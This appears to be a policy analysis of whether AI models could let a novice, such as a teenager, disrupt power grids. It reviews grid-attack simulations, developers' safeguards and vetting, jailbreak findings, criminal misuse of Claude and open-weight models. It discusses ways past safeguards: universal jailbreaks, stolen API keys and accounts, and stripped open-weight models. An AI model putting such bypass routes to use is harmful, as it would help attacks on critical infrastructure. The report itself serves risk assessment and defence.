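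Owners of grid batteries often hire outside companies to operate them. These companies decide when each battery should charge or discharge and send the commands through a cloud platform. According to Help Net Security, several such platforms each control hundreds of megawatts at sites that belong to different firms. Two or three platforms might therefore control more than the 1,320 megawatts that Britain's grid has to be able to survive losing. Breaking into a platform is also ordinary IT hacking, which is what AI agents do best, and the platform is already set up to operate every battery. AISI and Booz Allen did not include such a platform in their tests. The damage an intruder could do depends heavily on whether the platform's owner limits or checks unusual commands.

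The most alarming figures come from a model called GRIDLOCK. Centrii's *New Modeling Shows 92% Probability of a Major Attack* (2026) puts the chance of a major attack on battery storage by 2031 at 92 percent with average security, and at 61 percent under the strictest scenario, with mandatory certification and regular drills. In Texas, an attacker who took over 1,500 battery units, or 5.4 percent of the fleet, could destabilise the grid and affect 30 million people. For Britain, Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) reports that taking over about 400 units, or 29 percent of capacity, could cause a blackout affecting all 67 million people.

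Centrii ran its simulation 10,000 times, but repetition doesn't make its assumptions more reliable. It assumed a rate at which attackers would get into batteries, and that their abilities would grow by 15 percent a year and storage by 25 to 35 percent a year. It also assumed that someone with intermediate skill would have a 35 to 70 percent chance of getting in through a cloud platform within two to five weeks. Help Net Security concludes that the results reflect these assumptions at least as much as they reflect the grid. Centrii, which sells security services to energy companies, says all its figures are "modeled, not observed".

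Some of the results are hard to reconcile with other evidence. In Texas, 1,500 one-megawatt units supply 1,500 megawatts. Britain's grid has to survive a larger loss than that in rare cases, and the limit in Texas is higher still. Batteries can switch from supplying power to drawing it, which would double the change to 3,000 megawatts, but only if all of them were discharging at full power when the attack began. In Britain, 29 percent of battery capacity is about 2,000 megawatts. Lightning caused the loss of almost as much supply there in 2019, and load shedding limited the outage to 1.1 million customers for less than an hour. An attacker with continuing control could do more harm than lightning, but a loss of that size doesn't by itself black out the country.

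Centrii's cost estimates are also open to question. Its estimate for Texas is $12 billion to $65 billion, which at GovAI's daily rate implies that 30 million people lose power for three days to two weeks. Its British estimate of £2 billion to £10 billion implies a blackout of seven hours to a day and a half. Narezzi told Batteries International that the attack would not damage the batteries. Once the platform's owner had locked the intruder out, operators could probably restore the grid within a day or so, much as they did in Spain and Portugal. One person who controlled a platform might be able to start a large blackout, but would have no obvious way to keep it going for a week.

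Solar equipment has a similar weakness. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) found 66,379 solar devices and monitoring systems that anyone could reach from the internet. At least 11,826 of them ran software with known flaws. Their count is higher than Forescout's in 2025, partly because they also searched for equipment that shows no brand name. Nearly two-thirds of the devices they found in a first search were still exposed four months later.

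They then used a computer model of the grid on Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island, to calculate the worst an attacker could do with the 571 exposed devices there. These devices control 41.1 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the island's peak demand. Solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, can change the local voltage as well as the supply of power. In the worst cases, the attacker could push the voltage far below the safe limit at 18 of the model's 37 connection points, in places to 73 percent of normal. The attacker could also overload six of its 89 lines by up to 12 percent. Low voltage or overloaded lines could damage equipment or make relays disconnect it.

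Raymaker and colleagues present this as an upper bound. They calculated the worst result for each line and connection point separately, so the results could not all happen together. They assumed that the attacker controls every exposed device at once, and they did not model load shedding. The voltage stays within limits if the attacker controls less than about 40 percent of the exposed capacity, so owners could remove much of the danger by taking devices off the public internet. Oahu's grid also has no connection to other grids that could support it, and the same 41.1 megawatts would have almost no effect on a grid the size of the Eastern Interconnection.

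Grid size matters in other simulations too. In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), an entire test grid collapses within 15 seconds of suddenly losing 1,115 megawatts of solar power from six plants. But that grid has a capacity of only about 10,600 megawatts, so the attack removes a tenth of it. *GRID-MRI* (2026) models the same loss during a winter with 25 percent higher demand and assumes a state-sponsored attacker. Both simulations start from the Polish attack of December 2025, but CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 sites would not have made the real Polish system unstable.

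Attackers could also try to disturb demand instead of supply. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of hacked thermostats that switch on and off every few minutes until the surges burn out transformers. According to Raymaker and colleagues, earlier studies of such attacks assumed that someone already controlled millions of household devices. Gaining that control would be harder to coordinate than attacking 50 utilities, unless one company manages all the devices.

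A data centre concentrates a comparable demand in one building, and its customers decide how hard its computers work. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) studied an attacker who rents graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, without breaking into anything. The attacker could destabilise a local electricity network by making 1,000 GPUs raise and lower their power use in rhythm. In extreme simulated cases, the disturbance set off a cascade that blacked out more than 80 percent of a large power system. The local network had a capacity of only one megawatt and got 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels, which made it unusually easy to destabilise. The calculation also assumed that all 1,000 GPUs were perfectly synchronised.

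A real experiment had a much smaller effect. With the operator's permission, *Rented Oscillations* (2026) varied the load on part of one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers, and the voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away changed by 0.2 volts, a small fraction of one percent of ordinary mains voltage. The experiment used only a small share of the machine, and batteries and flywheels probably absorbed part of the disturbance. A larger attempt would have a larger effect but would also cost more. Even at $2 an hour per processor, the teenager's $1,000 would rent 1,000 processors for only half an hour.

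## Could a teenager get and keep access to a capable model?

Anyone can open an account with a leading AI company in a few minutes, but the model they get will refuse to help with most of the steps in an attack on a utility. Many of the strongest test results come from models without such safeguards. For example, AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards before the Astra models took over Zero Energy. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI warns that its results do not necessarily show what ordinary users can get.

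A teenager who wants the abilities in those tests has to get past the safeguards, persuade the company to relax them, or use an open-weight model. An open-weight model is probably the easiest choice for anyone who can accept abilities some months behind those of the newest models.

### What an ordinary account allows

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. Companies look for suspicious patterns in an account's history and can restrict or ban the user.

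In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has strict classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. Anthropic later explained that Fable 5 should always block the use of hacking to manipulate power, water and other physical processes. Anthropic also blocks security tests of industrial control systems, which professionals do legitimately, because it can't yet reliably tell who is asking. The classifiers should therefore block a teenager who asks for help attacking a substation, even if they claim to be testing its security.

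Fable 5's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When they block a request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

OpenAI uses similar layers for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier picks out messages about hacking, and a second model reads them and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that accounts that seem risky get a stricter version of the model, which refuses most requests that could help with either defense or attack. Repeated attempts to build attacks can lead to a ban. OpenAI also has extra protections for users it believes are under 18, but they cover matters such as self-harm and eating disorders, so a teenager asking about hacking faces much the same limits as an adult.

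OpenAI measured how much the safeguards hold back two of its models by comparing ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders.

| Tasks completed | Ordinary access | Vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a working exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Creating a working exploit, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulating an attacker, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

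Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but an ordinary user gets slightly less help from it. Releasing a more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily give the public more dangerous help. But these tasks mostly concern software, so they are evidence about level 1. They also don't show how often the model would help with simpler steps, which matters because many of the intrusions described earlier needed no exploit.

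Less is public about Google's safeguards. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum, lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models whose most capable hacking configurations require separate access. Google is also helping Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft draft a common scale for rating safeguard failures.

### Identity checks for the strongest features

Security professionals need help that the safeguards block, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer them less restricted versions of their models. Applying to OpenAI's programme as an individual involves a government ID and further identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant also needs a paid plan and a physical security key, and may use the model only on systems they own or have permission to test, according to OpenAI's help pages.

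Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can join only the lowest, which is for defensive work, and must prove their identity and describe what they do. Organisations can apply for the other two, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier. The programme normally requires members to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

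A teenager with no security work to describe would probably fail these checks. If one lied successfully, the company would have a name and a record of every request, and the model would still be restricted. Even for vetted defenders, Astra completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's test of more advanced cyber tasks.

Stealing a verified user's account would avoid the ID check. OpenAI lists stolen identities as a threat, and the physical key should make account theft much harder. The theft would itself be a difficult attack for a beginner, who would have to complete it before getting the model's help with attacking the grid.

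### How well the safeguards hold

Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Monitoring adds another layer of protection after refusals. In a deliberately difficult test for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI found that its monitoring flagged 80.6 percent of high-risk cyber cases, compared with 94.8 percent of biological ones.

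An attack takes many requests, so a monitor that misses one case in five has several chances to catch it. If each miss were independent, a user would get three dangerous requests in a row past the monitor less than 1 percent of the time (0.194³ ≈ 0.7 percent). But a disguise that works once will often work again, so developers worry most about "universal jailbreaks", methods of bypassing the safeguards that work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

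AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up more. The safeguards had serious gaps in the summer of 2026, but a beginner would have had much more trouble finding them. AISI's testers are experts, and OpenAI had shown them its exact policies and the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker couldn't see.

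OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. The best method it found let the model solve 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI made changes. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal testers found new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI says it has addressed.

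Even a minor failure in a model's safeguards can interrupt access for all users, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended everyone's access for almost three weeks. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, the method had revealed only flaws that several weaker models could also find.

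According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will eventually find a universal one.

A teenager might not have to find a bypass, because other people publish them. Within days of Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have one, but Anthropic denied that it was real (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A beginner can't easily tell a working method from a boast. Developers can also read published methods and block them, so a method may not work for long, though an agent that can take over a network in 15 hours needs it only for that long.

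### Misuse that got through

Criminals have already used Anthropic's less restricted models in attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Some were individuals who attacked many victims at once, which Anthropic thinks would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

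A group of suspected members of the criminal network ShinyHunters went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes. If the claim was true, they could have caused level 2 harm, but Anthropic doesn't report that they did. The rest of the ShinyHunters activity was data theft and extortion, which is level 1.

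The attackers also found ways to keep their access to AI. One used a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a paid AI account, for about three weeks. Banning the account disables the key, but the thief can still steal another. Three weeks is long enough for more than 30 attacks of the length that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy, though the stolen key gave access to Claude, not Astra.

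None of these attackers used Fable or Mythos models for hacking. Strict safeguards may have kept them away, but Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about two of the nine months. The report covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected, so it does not show how often misuse succeeds. Most of the individuals it describes were running established criminal businesses, so they are poor examples of beginners.

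### What developers count as dangerous

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

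OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios for Astra include disrupting industrial control systems. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, including for small operations, which is close to the question about the teenager. But the Critical threshold concerns well-protected targets, and a small utility may not be one. GPT-5.5 succeeded in most of its PLCBench runs without reaching that threshold. A model can therefore be well below Critical and still help someone cause level 2 harm.

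In an older policy, Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programmers, based its threshold on an attacker who is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The teenager has perhaps a summer holiday, no such talent and $1,000. At $168 per attempt, the median price of taking over Zero Energy, the student could afford almost 6,000 attempts and the teenager could afford five. If a model is too weak for Magic's student to succeed, the teenager should fail too. Even with a model that is strong enough for the student, the teenager might run out of money, but this gap will shrink as prices fall. If prices halved ten times, $1,000 would buy about as many attempts as $1 million does now. The gap in talent already matters less than it did when Magic wrote the policy, because an agent can do much of the work by itself.

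Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also gives more weight to skilled attackers. The highest "capability gain" score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, and one that helps only novices would score lower. This makes sense for the largest attacks, which need many kinds of expertise, but it may underrate help that would let thousands of beginners attack small, badly protected sites.

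The scale also measures the gain over tools that people can already get. A jailbreak that gave attackers something new in June could score zero a year later for the same answers if free models could provide them by then.

### Open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model can change it, and The Decoder reports that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass. The developer can't ban these users or withdraw the model. An open-weight model therefore removes nearly every obstacle described so far, though its main disadvantage for an attacker is that it is less capable.

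AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI since 2023 and has consistently found closed models ahead of open ones. It currently estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are four to seven months behind. A separate study estimated that GLM-5, an earlier model, was 5.7 months behind on offensive tasks, according to a summary from the newsletter Import AI republished by 4o4 AI. AISI's estimate is more credible because two groups using different tests got such similar results.

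OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model of similar ability should appear between January and April 2027, which fits the NCSC's forecast. A teenager could then have a model that can take over a simulated company network, and nobody could enforce safeguards on the model.

Open-weight models may lag further behind frontier models on industrial equipment. In PLCBench, DeepSeek V4-Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5, although the two were released at most a few months apart. In Frenos's tests, however, the best open-weight model wrote better attack plans than three frontier models. PLCBench is probably the better guide to what an agent could do to a machine, because it tested actions rather than plans. A good harness could make up for some of an open-weight model's weakness, as one seems to have done for Claude Sonnet in Booz Allen's tests.

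Running a large open-weight model costs more than downloading it. The largest ones need roughly a server with eight data-centre GPUs, which typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Renting such a server at $2 an hour per GPU costs $16 an hour, so the teenager's $1,000 budget pays for about 62 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so an open-weight model that was as good and as fast could make one such attempt within that budget.

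Paying a hosting company for each request is usually cheaper, because many customers share the same machines. But the host has the user's payment details and possibly records of their requests, and it can close the account. Small open-weight models run on a gaming computer for little more than the cost of electricity. Nobody else sees what the user does with them, but they are much less capable.

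A lag of four to seven months is about as long as the average wait for a fix at a power plant that installs updates once a year. Utilities and their suppliers can use a frontier model to look for flaws before attackers have an unrestricted model of the same ability. The delay helps a utility much less if it still uses factory passwords, since the open-weight models of 2026 may already be good enough to attack it.

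### Motive, traces and arrest

Most teenagers who could get such a model would not want to attack a power grid. Those who did might want attention, revenge or the approval of friends online, and some might just be curious about what an agent would do. Since an agent can keep working after its user loses interest, a passing impulse may now be enough to start an attack. But setting up a model, dealing with refusals and trying again after a failure still take some patience, and many teenagers would presumably give up.

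Someone who uses a commercial model leaves a record with its provider. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study misuse and, according to its threat report, has passed information to the authorities in some cases. Such a record could identify an intruder even if the utility had kept no useful logs. AISI points out that running an open-weight model on a home computer sends no data back to the developer. The attacker's connection to the utility may still leave traces, but a small utility without monitoring might never look for them.

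Young hackers have often given themselves away through small mistakes. US prosecutors allege that one of the two teenagers charged over the Transport for London attack bought gift cards with cryptocurrency from a server used in the scheme, and that the cards paid for food deliveries to his building. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report exposed his server's address and several of his access codes. Beginners who rely on an agent are unlikely to do better, because they can't judge which traces it has left.

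Hacking can lead to a long prison sentence. In October 2025 a court sentenced Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old American student, to four years in prison for hacking and extorting PowerSchool, a company that stores data on tens of millions of schoolchildren. British law allows up to 14 years for a hack that seriously disrupts the energy supply, and life if it causes serious injury or death. Courts often treat minors more leniently.

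Deterrence should work best on people who understand these risks and have time to think about them, such as a student hoping for a career in computer security. It is weaker for someone who feels anonymous, wants to become notorious or doesn't realise that an experiment could stop real machinery. Even arrest may not stop someone. Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager in the hacking group Lapsus$, was on bail in September 2022 when he broke into the games company Rockstar from a hotel room. Police had taken his laptop, so he used a phone and the hotel's television. A judge later ordered him to stay in a secure hospital indefinitely.

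Fewer attempts still mean less risk. If safeguards and fear of prison stopped nine out of ten of the 10,000 attackers in the earlier example, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. The remaining attackers would probably be the most determined, though, so the real reduction would be smaller.

The police also usually act too late to protect the victim. British prosecutors charged the two suspects in the Transport for London case about a year after the attack. An agent might get through a company's network in less than a day, and the utility would have had to restore the power before anyone identified the teenager.
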